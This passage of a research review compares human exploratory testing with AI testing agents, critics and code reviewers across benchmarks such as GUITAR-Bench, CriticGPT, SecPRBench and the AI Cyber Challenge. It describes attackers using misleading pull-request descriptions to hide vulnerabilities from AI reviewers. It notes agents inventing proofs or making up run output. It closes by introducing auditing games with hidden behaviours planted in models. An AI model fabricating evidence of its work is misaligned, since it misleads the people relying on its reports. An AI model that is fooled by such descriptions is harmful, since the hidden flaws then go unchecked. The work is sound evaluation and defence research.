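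Another objection is that each student had only one exploratory session. Practising testers return to the same area several times, starting with a quick survey and using what they learn to plan deeper sessions. The students had no chance to do this, so the experiment provides little evidence about a checker that writes a new charter after each session.

Bolton also thinks that counting bugs misses much of what testers produce. A tester who stops to investigate one bug will report fewer bugs, but the developers may learn more. The checker in the travel example spent more than forty conversations confirming and explaining a single failure, and it would score one on a simple count of defects.

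Bolton's most serious complaint is that the 2007 paper left seven hours of preparation out of its measure of efficiency. Itkonen and Mäntylä later included those hours and found that exploratory testing uncovered 1.64 more defects per hour. Their recalculation answers the complaint for a program tested only once, but it overstates the preparation time per use for test cases that a team will reuse. One reader defended the experiment in a comment under Bolton's article, arguing that computer science students are not people off the street and that advocates of exploratory testing had offered no data of their own.

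### What depends on the tester

The 2014 experiment partly tests Bolton's argument about skill, because the practitioners averaged four years of testing experience and the students less than four months. Practitioners who explored found an average of 10.0 defects and students 7.5 (p = 0.07). With written cases, the averages were 2.6 and 1.4 (p = 0.15). Experience seemed to help with both methods, although neither difference was significant. In both groups, explorers found far more defects than testers with written cases. Afzal and colleagues suggest that experience mattered little because everyone knows how a text editor should behave.

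Exploratory testing seems harder for testers when the product is unfamiliar. The Polish testers rated it harder to carry out than written cases on all three products. Seventeen of the 30 had used exploratory testing professionally, compared with 27 who had used written cases.

Itkonen and colleagues filmed eight professional testers exploring their own companies' products and analysed 91 moments when a tester recognised a failure. The testers relied on three kinds of knowledge: how users work and what they need, how the system fits together, and how software should behave in general. They sometimes used this knowledge to aim a test at a known risk, but mostly they used it as an oracle, that is, to judge whether the software's behaviour was correct.

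About 80% of the failures that testers recognised through knowledge of the users' field were visible at once or needed only one input or action. Almost anybody could have triggered them, but a tester who didn't know the field might not have noticed that the result was wrong. Similarly, running more probes will not make up for an AI checker's ignorance of what its target is supposed to do. A checker that tests a medical or legal agent may trigger many failures without recognising them.

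About a fifth of the failures appeared in features the tester was not trying to test. A script that compares one output with one expected result would miss such side effects. But the study was small, and the testers seemed to concentrate harder and find more defects when a researcher was watching.

People who are not professional testers often have the relevant knowledge. Itkonen and colleagues examined 4,923 defect reports from three software companies. Specialist testers had submitted only 9.8% of them, compared with 18% from customers, 17% from developers and 17% from managers. Most of the rest came from support, sales and other staff. The figures do not measure skill at exploration, because one company had no specialist testers and many of the reports may have come from ordinary use, but they do show how many defect reports a company would lose by relying on its test team alone.

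Different people also find different defects. In the jEdit replication, each student explored half of the tested features and used written test cases on the other half. The average student found about 11.5 of the 48 known defects (24%), while the class together found 46 (96%). A review of testing experiments by Natalia Juristo and colleagues, summarised by Itkonen and Mäntylä, concluded that combining testers reveals more faults than combining techniques. A company with one tester who already explores may therefore gain more from adding a second tester than from teaching the first another method, though the gain depends on how much the two testers differ.

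### Coverage, tracking and repeatability

At two companies that used session-based exploratory testing, Itkonen recorded 4.8 and 8.7 defects per hour, compared with fewer than three per hour in two laboratory experiments that used written test cases. The products differed, so the method may not explain the gap. In interviews at three companies, practitioners valued exploratory testing because it gave quick feedback and because they could not write a test case for every combination of features, but they also named several weaknesses.

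The biggest problem was coverage. Testers had limited time and had to guess where the weak spots were. *Guided Bug Crush* (2022) reports that ten people with more than three years' experience of testing apps explored Android apps they had not used before. On average they reached only 57% of each app's activities, which are roughly its screens. They revisited pages they had already seen, and some hesitated for a long time, not knowing what to do next. Students in the jEdit replication likewise rated their coverage as lower when they explored, though complaints about poor coverage were about equally common with both methods.

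Exploratory testing is hard to track because testers leave few records, so a manager may not know what they have tested. A log would give the manager a record, but many of the jEdit students felt that writing one interrupted their testing, and they found it hard to decide how much detail to include.

Poor records also make failures harder to repeat. At one of the three companies, a single task could take a hundred steps or more, and a tester who had not noted them might be unable to reproduce a failure. Practitioners in the focus groups for *Exploratory Testing* (2017) raised the same problem and also mentioned weak coverage of a product's formal requirements. The paper describes five levels of freedom between fully scripted and fully exploratory testing and recommends combining them. In *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (2017), practitioners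 recommended spending 21% of the available time on fully scripted testing, mainly to verify requirements and make defects reproducible. They favoured the more exploratory levels for finding unknown defects.

An AI checker would avoid some of these problems, since its harness can record every action without interrupting the work. Coverage would still be hard to measure. A researcher can count how many of an app's screens a tester has visited, but there is no complete list of what an agent might do in open-ended conversations.

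## Experiments with AI agents exploring software that contains planted defects

In the jEdit experiments, explorers had no list of expected results and relied on their own sense of how a text editor should behave. *GUITAR-Bench* tests AI agents under similar conditions. It gives each agent a running web application and a general instruction to look around and report any defects, but no test cases or description of what the application should do. The agent sees the application only through screenshots, clicks and types as a user would, and may take up to 300 actions. The benchmark has 95 planted defects across 20 applications, ten of them open-source projects and ten imitations of commercial products such as Gmail and Notion. The seven agents tested found between 6.3% and 72.6% of the defects.

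### How the defects were planted

The defects are based on real bug fixes in 22 open-source projects. A language model described a sample of these fixes in general terms and grouped them into 26 patterns. Each pattern describes the correct behaviour, the interaction that reveals the defect and the kind of code where it can occur. One pattern, drawn from 15 fixes in 12 projects, is a button or link that does nothing because its click handler is missing.

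The model planted each defect by making a small edit to an application's source code, in the style of the surrounding code. It also wrote down the correct behaviour, the symptom a user would see and a short script of clicks and typing that should produce the symptom. An automated procedure ran the script on a clean copy and on the edited copy, and a second model compared the screenshots. Only defects whose predicted symptom appeared in the edited copy were kept. Human reviewers then tried 103 of these by hand, with two reviewers per defect, and 95 passed.

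Replaying the script avoids a problem from the experiments with failing tools, where some planted faults had no effect. It confirms that every defect in GUITAR-Bench can be triggered and seen, so any defect an agent doesn't report is one it missed. But this check also excludes faults that appear only occasionally or leave no trace on the screen. The travel agent's intermittent false payment message might well have failed it.

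### Where the best agent lost defects

The best agent was Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *GUITAR-Bench* tracks each defect through several stages. An agent reaches a defect when the part of the interface that triggers it appears on the screen. It triggers the defect by performing the action that activates it or, for a purely visual fault, by bringing the faulty element into view. It must then recognise the symptom as a fault and report it, which together count as one stage. The table tracks the 95 defects through these stages for this model in Claude Code and in a much simpler harness (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and working procedure).

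| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reached | Triggered | Recognised and reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Claude Code | 90 | 79 | 69 |
| In the simple harness | about 80 | 65 | 40 |

In Claude Code, the model reached 94.7% of the defects but missed 27.4%. Of the 26 it missed, it never reached 5, reached 11 without triggering them, and triggered 10 without recognising them.

Some defects are hard to trigger because they need an unusual sequence of actions. In one application, the "Create" button turns grey as soon as anyone types in the search box, so an agent will find the defect only if it starts a search and then tries to create something. None of the six agents in the simple harness found any defect of this type. Agents also missed defects that were visible on screen. One asked a converter for the Roman numeral for 421, got CDXX, which is 420, and noted that the converter worked normally. Another clicked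 on a contact called Alex John, landed in a chat with Taylor, and typed a greeting.

Defects far from the entry page were no harder to find. The best agent found 73.9% of those at least three interactions away and 72.2% of the rest. It did worse when the symptom appeared on a later screen than the one where the agent triggered the defect. It found 4 of these 8 defects and 65 of the other 87. In one of the eight, the user creates a storage area in an imitation of a cloud console. The list of storage areas shows it correctly, but the activity log on the dashboard names a different one. The agent has to remember what it created and compare that with the log. No agent in the simple harness found more than two of the eight. Six of the seven agents had lower recall on them than on the rest, but with only eight defects the size of the gap is very uncertain.

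### Why agents overlook faults they have triggered

Agents that operate graphical programs usually learn to complete tasks, which can make them poor testers. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names two ways this happens. In goal-oriented masking, the agent treats a fault as an obstacle and works around it without reporting it. In execution-bias attribution, the agent notices that something went wrong but assumes it clicked in the wrong place. Existing agents did one or the other in a to-do application whose "Clear Completed" command fails to remove completed tasks.

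GUITester divides the work among four agents to prevent this. A planner adds small tests to the task, such as submitting an empty field, and an executor carries out the steps. A monitor stops the executor whenever a step has an unexpected result, without deciding why. A fourth agent then reviews the screenshots, with the clicks marked, and decides whether the executor or the application was at fault.

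Gao and colleagues tested GUITester on 26 defects in 12 Android applications, all reported by users rather than planted. With three attempts per task, the best existing agent had a recall of 26.95%. GUITester, with the same model as its executor, reached 47.9%. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 48.90%, compared with 33.35% for the existing agent. The division of labour may not explain the whole gain, because GUITester's planner, monitor and reviewer ran on larger general-purpose models that the existing agent did not have. The 143 tasks also led the agents past the defects, so the experiment tested whether they could recognise a defect more than whether they could decide where to look.

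*GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a larger benchmark that stronger models have the same weakness. The benchmark covers 508 reported defects in 61 Android applications and again supplies the navigation tasks. The table gives average recall at each stage for three kinds of system.

| Kind of system | Reached | Triggered | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 93.7% | 85.7% | 51.4% |
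| General models | 85.4% | 75.5% | 36.5% |
| Models specialised in operating interfaces | 48.9% | 40.3% | 4.2% |

For all three, the defects triggered but not reported outnumbered those reached but not triggered. The best system, again Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, reported 57.0% of the defects.

Adding separate verifiers, which check the screens and the application's responses for faults, raised recall from 36.4% to 61.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 7.5% to 57.0% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialised in operating interfaces. However, Chen and colleagues designed the verifiers to judge against written criteria for correct behaviour, which came from the same bug reports as the defects. An agent exploring a new product would have no such criteria, so a verifier would probably help it less. The professional testers whom Itkonen filmed used their knowledge mainly to judge results, and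 much of what these AI agents lack is that kind of knowledge.

### Harness, budget and repeated runs

The simple harness in *GUITAR-Bench* gives the model its three most recent screenshots, a set of notes and a list of the pages it has visited. Claude Opus 5.5 found 42.1% of the planted defects in this harness and 72.6% in Claude Code, which has its own planning and memory. Of the 29 extra defects it found in Claude Code, about 15 came from better recognition of defects, 10 from reaching more of the interface and 4 from triggering more of the defects in the parts it reached.

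Two other models gained little or nothing from Claude Code. Recall fell by 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and rose by 4.3 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Both changes are smaller than the variation between runs, since recall over four runs in the simple harness ranged from 15.8% to 27.4% for DeepSeek and from 18.9% to 31.6% for GLM. Compared with the four-run averages, recall with Claude Code was slightly higher for DeepSeek and slightly lower for GLM. On the Android defects of *GUITestScape*, however, Claude Code raised DeepSeek's recall from 26.0% to 42.5%. A harness that works well with one model or one kind of application may therefore do little for another, so a recall figure describes the combination of model, harness and application, not the model alone.

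Using a better harness helped more than allowing more actions. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 found 37.9% of the defects in its first 100 actions, and raising the limit from 300 to 500 actions added only three defects. In the simple harness, the same increase added ten, but the share of defects found was still about 20 percentage points lower than with 300 actions in Claude Code.

Running an agent again from the beginning also finds defects that earlier runs missed. A single run of GLM in the simple harness found 24.7% of the defects on average, two runs together found 34.9%, and four together found 45.3%. The gains shrink quickly as runs are added. Four runs of DeepSeek together found only 35.8%.

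### False reports

The best agent submitted 237 reports, of which 31.2% matched a planted defect. That is about 74 reports for 69 defects, so a few were duplicates. Some of the other 163 reports were also correct, because the applications already had defects before more were planted. *GUITAR-Bench* includes a check of 20 unmatched reports, and 11 of them described real defects. If that sample is representative, about 70% of the agent's reports were correct and about 30% were false. That false-report rate is not far above the 22.6% for students who explored jEdit in the replication, although the two studies counted false reports differently and a sample of 20 is small.

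Weaker agents produced far more false reports. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the simple harness had a precision of 10.0%, and only 1 of the 20 checked reports that matched no planted defect was real, which suggests that about six out of seven of its reports were false. The best agent did not achieve its recall by reporting everything that looked odd, since the model it used submitted 383 reports in the simple harness and found 29 fewer defects there.

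### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Because the number of planted defects is known, these results can test the capture–recapture method, which estimates a total from the overlap between two testers' lists. The best agent found 69 defects, and the other six together found 53. These two lists share 45 defects and contain 77 different ones, which leaves 18 that no agent found. The method estimates the total as 69 × 53 / 45, or about 81. A developer relying on this estimate would expect about 4 undiscovered defects, but there were 18.

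The estimate is too low because the agents tended to miss the same defects. The best agent found 45 of the 53 defects that the others found (85%), but only 24 of the 42 that they missed (57%). The formula assumes that these two rates are equal. If they had been, about 11 defects would have been missing from both lists, instead of 18.

Two runs of the same agent give an even worse estimate. For an average pair of runs, the formula gives a total of about 32 defects for DeepSeek and about 39 for GLM. Both estimates are far below 95, and lower even than the 34 and 43 defects that four runs of each agent found. Repeated runs mostly measure how many defects that agent can find.

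Other work suggests that such blind spots are common. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents search whole code repositories for bugs. Among bugs of the same type, those that one model reported in different runs overlapped with each other about six times as much as with those the maintainers later fixed. Models also share blind spots when they write fixed tests. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), three models wrote test suites for programs with 12,130 planted faults. The best suite caught 54%, and all three together caught only 59%.

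Deliberately varying the agents may reduce the overlap. *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM* (2026) reports that nine agents with different user personas together found substantially more distinct bugs than nine runs of an agent without a persona. Varying the agents should reveal more defects, but it would not make the estimate reliable, since agents with different personas may still all fail to recognise the same faults.

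### The missing comparison with a scripted test suite

None of these benchmarks runs a scripted test suite on the same defects at equal cost, so they measure how many defects an exploring agent finds but can't show whether scripted tests would have found fewer. *WebTestPilot* (2026) uses four web applications that have test scripts written by people, but compares its bug detection only with that of other agents. *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares an exploring agent with other automated methods on 20 tasks from two commercial online games. The agent detected 15 bugs and the best other method detected 9, but the other methods were also agents that chose their own actions.

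*Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang et al., 2026) compared exploring running programs with only reading their code. It used 102 web applications written by an AI agent, with bugs that arose as the agent wrote them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.6 out of 100 for recall when it explored the applications and 35.9 when it only read the code. The difference in precision was much larger, with scores of 38.3 and 10.6. Running the program therefore helped mainly by showing which suspected bugs were real. The recall scores may be too high, because the list of bugs contains only those that human testers or AI models had already found.

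The closest study with planted faults, *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), tested customer-service agents. The researchers planted eight faults in an airline agent and eight in a retail agent, each by rewriting one passage of the agent's instructions to require different behaviour. They then ran three sets of tests, all based on the same 24 exploratory conversations with each original agent.

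| Set of tests | Airline tests | Airline faults found | Retail tests | Retail faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaT² | 300 | 8 of 8 | 276 | 4 of 8 |
| Written directly from the conversations | 126 | 6 of 8 | 83 | 1 of 8 |
| AgentEval, an earlier method | 90 | 5 of 8 | 83 | 2 of 8 |

AdaT² found the most faults, but it also had two to three times as many tests as the others. No agent explored the faulty versions. The tests were written with the help of exploration but fixed before they were run on those versions, so the experiment compares three fixed evaluations. All three missed the same four retail faults.

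Lin and colleagues also tested whether AdaT² benefits from adapting to results as it writes tests. Choosing test variations adaptively rather than at random reduced the attempts needed to write 50 tests from about 75 to 52 for the airline agent and from about 71 to 53 for the retail agent. It did not produce more tests that the agent failed. These runs used the original agents, which had few faults to find, so adaptation may help more with agents that have more faults.

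The best comparison at an equal number of runs is still the one by Quan and colleagues, in which AgenTest exposed several times as many broken rules as the handwritten tasks of τ²-bench. Part of that gap comes from how the runs were judged. The handwritten tasks judge a conversation mainly by the final state of the database, but about 60% of the runs in which AgenTest exposed a bug showed no sign of it there. Reviewers checked only the violations that τ²-bench's own judge reported, so any it missed were not counted. The costs also differed, because AgenTest used a strong model to write and judge its tests, while people had written the τ²-bench tasks in advance.

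The ten open-source applications in GUITAR-Bench would suit a proper comparison between scripted tests and an exploring agent. A team could write test scripts for the clean versions, plant the defects afterwards, and give the scripts and the agent the same total budget, including the time spent writing scripts. As in the experiments with human testers, the result would depend on how many versions of the program the scripts were used to test, because the writing time would be spread across them. The scripts would also have an advantage in recognising faults, because the people who wrote them would have seen the correct behaviour. In practice, a fixed evaluation has the same advantage when it checks a new version of a program that used to work, but not when the program has been wrong from the start.

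## Experiments with AI critics and code reviewers

The agents in *GUITAR-Bench* saw a program only through its screen. Other checkers read the source code and point out mistakes. The simplest critics read a piece of code once and list their objections. They run no tests, so they aren't doing exploratory testing. Newer code reviewers can also search the rest of the code base, run the code and try to reproduce a suspected bug, using each result to decide what to do next. Comparing critics with these reviewers helps show what exploration adds.

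### CriticGPT

OpenAI first tried critics on summaries, and reported in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that people found flaws much more often when they could read a model's critique. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to code. Its critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote comments on particular lines.

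Most of CriticGPT's training data came from a procedure called tampering. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, but did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. Contractors could agree more easily on which critique was better when they knew where the bug was. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, even on bugs that contractors had not inserted.

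CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool of contractors, and so did ChatGPT without special training. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and consult manuals, while the models could only read. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. They expect that some people could outperform the models.

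Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more trivial complaints and more invented bugs. CriticGPT could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing among them with a larger or smaller bonus for length. People who started from CriticGPT's comments, deleting some and adding others, wrote much more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

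In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless. Most did not involve code. A person checked each answer in which CriticGPT reported a problem, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated answers that had been rated flawless, without seeing a critique, 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because the 24% covers only answers that it had flagged.

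Critics did not significantly help contractors decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes and did not run either solution. OpenAI had generated many solutions to find wrong ones that looked convincing, and an early critic could not spot the bugs in them.

### Natural bugs in real code changes

CriticGPT reviewed short, self-contained answers. Three benchmarks from late 2026 instead use pull requests (proposed changes that other developers review before merging) and similar changes to large programs. The bugs in all three benchmarks arose naturally.

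*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents CRBugBench, which is built from 1,000 changes to open-source projects and 800 to one company's private code. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a collection of 265 changes that introduced security flaws into programs such as Firefox and OpenSSL. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests reviewers on 174 defects in open-source Python projects and measures how many of their comments are useful.

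| Benchmark | Changes | Best recall | What counts as finding the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, open-source part | 1,000 | 71.9% | One of the first five comments matches it |
| SecPRBench | 265 | 78.1% | A comment explains its cause |
| CR-Bench-v2 | 174 | 33.7% | A comment identifies it |

The low score on CR-Bench-v2 may reflect the models and set-ups tested rather than harder bugs. The study used older or smaller models, and the strongest was GPT-5.2. In the simpler of its two set-ups, the model read only the changed lines and answered once.

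Human reviewers found half of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench before the changes were merged. The other half were found later, and the researchers traced them back to the changes that introduced them. Agents received a copy of the project and the change, but were not told that the change contained a bug. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs found before merging and 64.2% of those found afterwards, at about $3 per review. Agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, which explained about a fifth of the performance gap.

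According to Yang and colleagues, people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the open-source bugs in CRBugBench. This figure depends on the benchmark's design, which credits people with the half of the bugs they found before merging, while the agent adds 64.2% of the other half. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, so the true share could be much lower. Still, the agent found many bugs that had escaped human review and missed a fifth of those that people had caught. People were relatively better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at catching severe bugs.

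SecPRBench tests more strictly whether an agent understood the flaw. For most of its cases, the researchers had an input that triggered the flaw in the changed program but not in the version before the change or in a repaired version. A judge model credited an agent only if the agent explained what went wrong. Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6, and the differences among the top four models were not statistically significant.

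All eight models tested in SecPRBench missed the same 23 flaws. If the models had missed flaws independently and every flaw had been equally hard to find, the expected number missed by all eight would have been about 0.05. Adding more models therefore helped much less than one would expect from their individual scores. The top four together found 241 of the 242 flaws that at least one of the eight found.

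In 68% of the misses, the agent commented on a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a pointer to memory that the program would later free. All eight agents commented on the right file, but four said that the program leaked the memory and the GPT models reported a logic error. On CRBugBench, six leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. The right file is easy to find in this kind of test because the change usually points to it. But agents exploring software through its interface also overlooked many faults that they had triggered.

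### How many comments are worth reading

Pereira and colleagues counted a comment as useful if it identified the known bug or made another valid suggestion. On CR-Bench-v2, 78.0% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. The three judge models often gave different counts of useful comments but mostly ranked the systems similarly, so the comparisons between systems are more reliable than the percentages.

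Asking a model to look for bugs it has missed may also produce more useless comments. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 criticise and revise its own reviews in *CR-Bench*, an earlier version of the benchmark. Recall rose from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the number of useful comments for each useless one fell from 5.11 to 1.95. This trade-off is not inevitable, since self-criticism in CR-Bench-v2 raised both recall and the share of useful comments for all four models tested. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the later study used three judges rather than one.

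On CRBugBench, asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a more comprehensive list of findings raised its recall by about five percentage points at a similar cost. The gain probably came mostly from the model reporting suspicions it had left out because the default prompt asks only for important findings. Yang and colleagues describe prompts like the new one as encouraging exploration, but on bugs that people had found before merging, the model read less with it (0.85 million tokens, down from 1.01 million) and made more comments (3.9 per review, up from 2.7). Claude Opus 5 already made about six comments per review, and the new prompt barely changed its recall.

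Specialised security tools can raise or lower a model's recall. On SecPRBench, OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because the model more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. With the harness, Opus found six flaws that all eight models had missed without such tools, but each report that identified one of these flaws contained more than a dozen findings. SecPRBench does not measure how many of the extra findings were false.

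*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI approached this trade-off in the reviewer it built after CriticGPT. The expected value of a comment is the probability that it is correct times the benefit if it is, minus the effort of checking it, minus the probability that it is wrong times the harm of a false alarm. For example, if a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty, a comment is worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments.

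### Why scores on inserted bugs do not carry over

The rule for choosing inserted bugs affects how hard they are to find. Suppose contractors insert equal numbers of easy bugs, which a critic has a 90% chance of catching on any try, and hard bugs, which it has a 30% chance of catching. The critic's recall on all the bugs is 60%. If contractors keep only the bugs that it misses at least once in three tries, they keep 27% of the easy bugs and 97% of the hard ones, and the critic's recall on the bugs they keep is about 43%.

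The natural bugs in the CriticGPT study were ones that a contractor had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers, so they were easier for people to find than the inserted bugs. They were also less severe. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs. An AI critic's advantage over people on inserted bugs may therefore be smaller on natural ones.

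Inserted bugs also differ in kind from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Without the search for longer critiques, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs. But ChatGPT had more training overall, and a version of ChatGPT whose training was closer to CriticGPT's did worse than CriticGPT. Practice on inserted bugs therefore seems to have helped with natural ones too, but less than one would expect from the scores on inserted bugs.

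Some benchmarks create vulnerable changes by undoing a later repair. This reintroduces a real flaw, but the change consists mostly of the lines the repair touched, which shows the reviewer where to look. SecPRBench uses the original changes that introduced the flaws, including unrelated edits. The agents' average recall was below 40% when a flaw's causes were spread over five or more files, compared with about 70% for flaws in a single file.

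Benchmarks of natural bugs also leave out some bugs. For CR-Bench-v2, a language model discarded any bug it judged impossible to detect from the code, and further filtering reduced 500 candidates to 174. SecPRBench includes only flaws that eventually became public, and undiscovered flaws may be harder to find.

### Descriptions that mislead the reviewer

A code reviewer usually reads the author's account of a change as well as the code. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) notes that PR-Agent and CodeRabbit, two automated review tools, both give the model the author's title and description. These can mislead a reviewer even when the author is honest. In a CRBugBench task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition should do, but the code did something else. Every model approved it. In another task, Claude Opus 5 treated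 the faulty line as correct and searched the rest of the file for code that deviated from it.

A dishonest author can exploit this trust. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises several experiments on the problem. In one by Alexopoulos and colleagues, attackers repeatedly revised misleading titles and descriptions, and hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review systems in commercial use. Crude reassurances, however, could make the reviewer more suspicious. Shahriar and colleagues found that cues such as the author's identity or an earlier "safe" verdict influenced all eight models they tested. The cues mainly changed how readily a model flagged code, and had less effect on its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code.

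Evidence on whether misleading comments fool AI reviewers is mixed. Thornton found that they had no significant effect on leading models in a test with 100 samples. But an attacker is much more dangerous if they can keep rewriting a description until the reviewer accepts it than if they write a single misleading comment. When an AI agent writes both a change and its description, a reviewer that trusts the description is relying on the agent it is supposed to check. Another experiment, ALIBI, found that hiding unverifiable comments from the reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them. Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on the author's account.

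### Reading code and running it

Most AI reviewers can run code but seldom do. On CRBugBench, reading and searching took up 75% of the agents' steps, and running code only 8%. When Claude Opus 5 ran code, it found a few bugs that other models had missed. In a review of yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, it collected about 25 archived web pages and ran the changed code. It reported that the code found video IDs in only two of the nine livestream pages it tested. Claude Opus 5 had higher recall than GPT-5.6 Sol and ran code in a larger share of its steps (9.7%, compared with 6.9%), but it also took about twice as many steps, so its higher recall may have had other causes.

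Some bugs are hard to find by reading code alone. In the first CR-Bench study, no system found any of the memory bugs, which developers usually discover from traces of a running program. Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole code base and run code than when it saw only the change. They added both abilities at once, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from running code. Hong and colleagues separated the two more clearly in an experiment with web applications, and found that running the program improved precision far more than recall.

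*AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI debugger that treats every bug report as a hypothesis to test. One agent first checks the report's factual claims. A second agent then writes a proof of concept, which is a script or input meant to trigger the bug, and repeatedly runs and revises it. A third agent reruns the final version and decides whether the result demonstrates the bug.

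The first agent can save a lot of work. In one case, it checked a report that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, called a function in a way that Rust does not allow. The agent found the call, compared two versions of Rust's documentation, and saw that the rule had changed. It rejected the report without writing a test.

The third agent is needed because AI agents also invent proofs. They may write a script that looks convincing but doesn't trigger the bug, or make up the output of a run. AnyPoC produced 37% more valid proofs for real bugs than general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports.

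Zhao and colleagues then used AnyPoC to filter more than 2,000 reports about 12 large programs, including Firefox and SQLite. They found 121 new bugs, of which developers have confirmed 108 and fixed 92. At most about 6% of the reports yielded a new, reproduced bug. Some of the others may have been correct, since failing to reproduce a bug doesn't prove it doesn't exist.

A reproduction also makes a report quicker to check. In the earlier example of when a comment is worth making, if a working proof of concept cuts the checking time from ten minutes to two, the threshold falls from 37.5% to 27.5%. The proof also makes the report much more likely to be correct. Scalable oversight relies on this kind of quick confirmation, which a reproduction provides only if the person can see that the test is fair.

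### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest experiment with systems that had to prove their findings was the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Automated systems searched open-source programs for security flaws and tried to repair them. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final round, held in 2025. Seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, most written by hand and modelled on past flaws.

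A system scored for finding a vulnerability only if it submitted an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. Wrong submissions lowered a team's score only slightly, by 6% at 50% accuracy and by almost nothing at 90%. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of supposed vulnerabilities, 5 of them false, to test whether the systems could tell which were real.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams in the final together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that teams found 22 of 59 (37%) and repaired 15 (25%) in the 2024 semifinal. The systems had improved by the final, but the final also had different tasks and looser computing limits. Both recall figures combine all teams' findings,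 so a single system may not have come close to 86%.

Five of the seven finalists combined fuzzing with language models that looked for vulnerabilities directly. In some systems, when the fuzzer got stuck at a part of the program, a model read the code there and wrote a script to generate inputs that might get past it. The fuzzer could also create variations of the inputs from a model's failed attempts.

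The planted vulnerabilities suited this approach because teams received ready-made entry points for feeding inputs to each program. The organisers did not score five challenges that lacked these entry points. A flaw that shows one customer another's data while the program runs normally would be harder to prove this way.

The teams also found 18 vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. After the semifinal, DARPA (2024) reported one such vulnerability, in the database program SQLite3.

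## Experiments with hidden behaviours planted in language models

In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system could prove that it had found a vulnerability by making the program crash. A language model that flatters its users or slants its answers towards one country's interests doesn't crash, so a checker can only describe the behaviour, and somebody has to decide whether the description is right. Researchers use auditing games to test how well checkers identify such behaviours. One team trains a model to have a secret behaviour, and another team has to find out what it is. The first team knows the answer, so it can score the second.

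### From human teams to auditing agents

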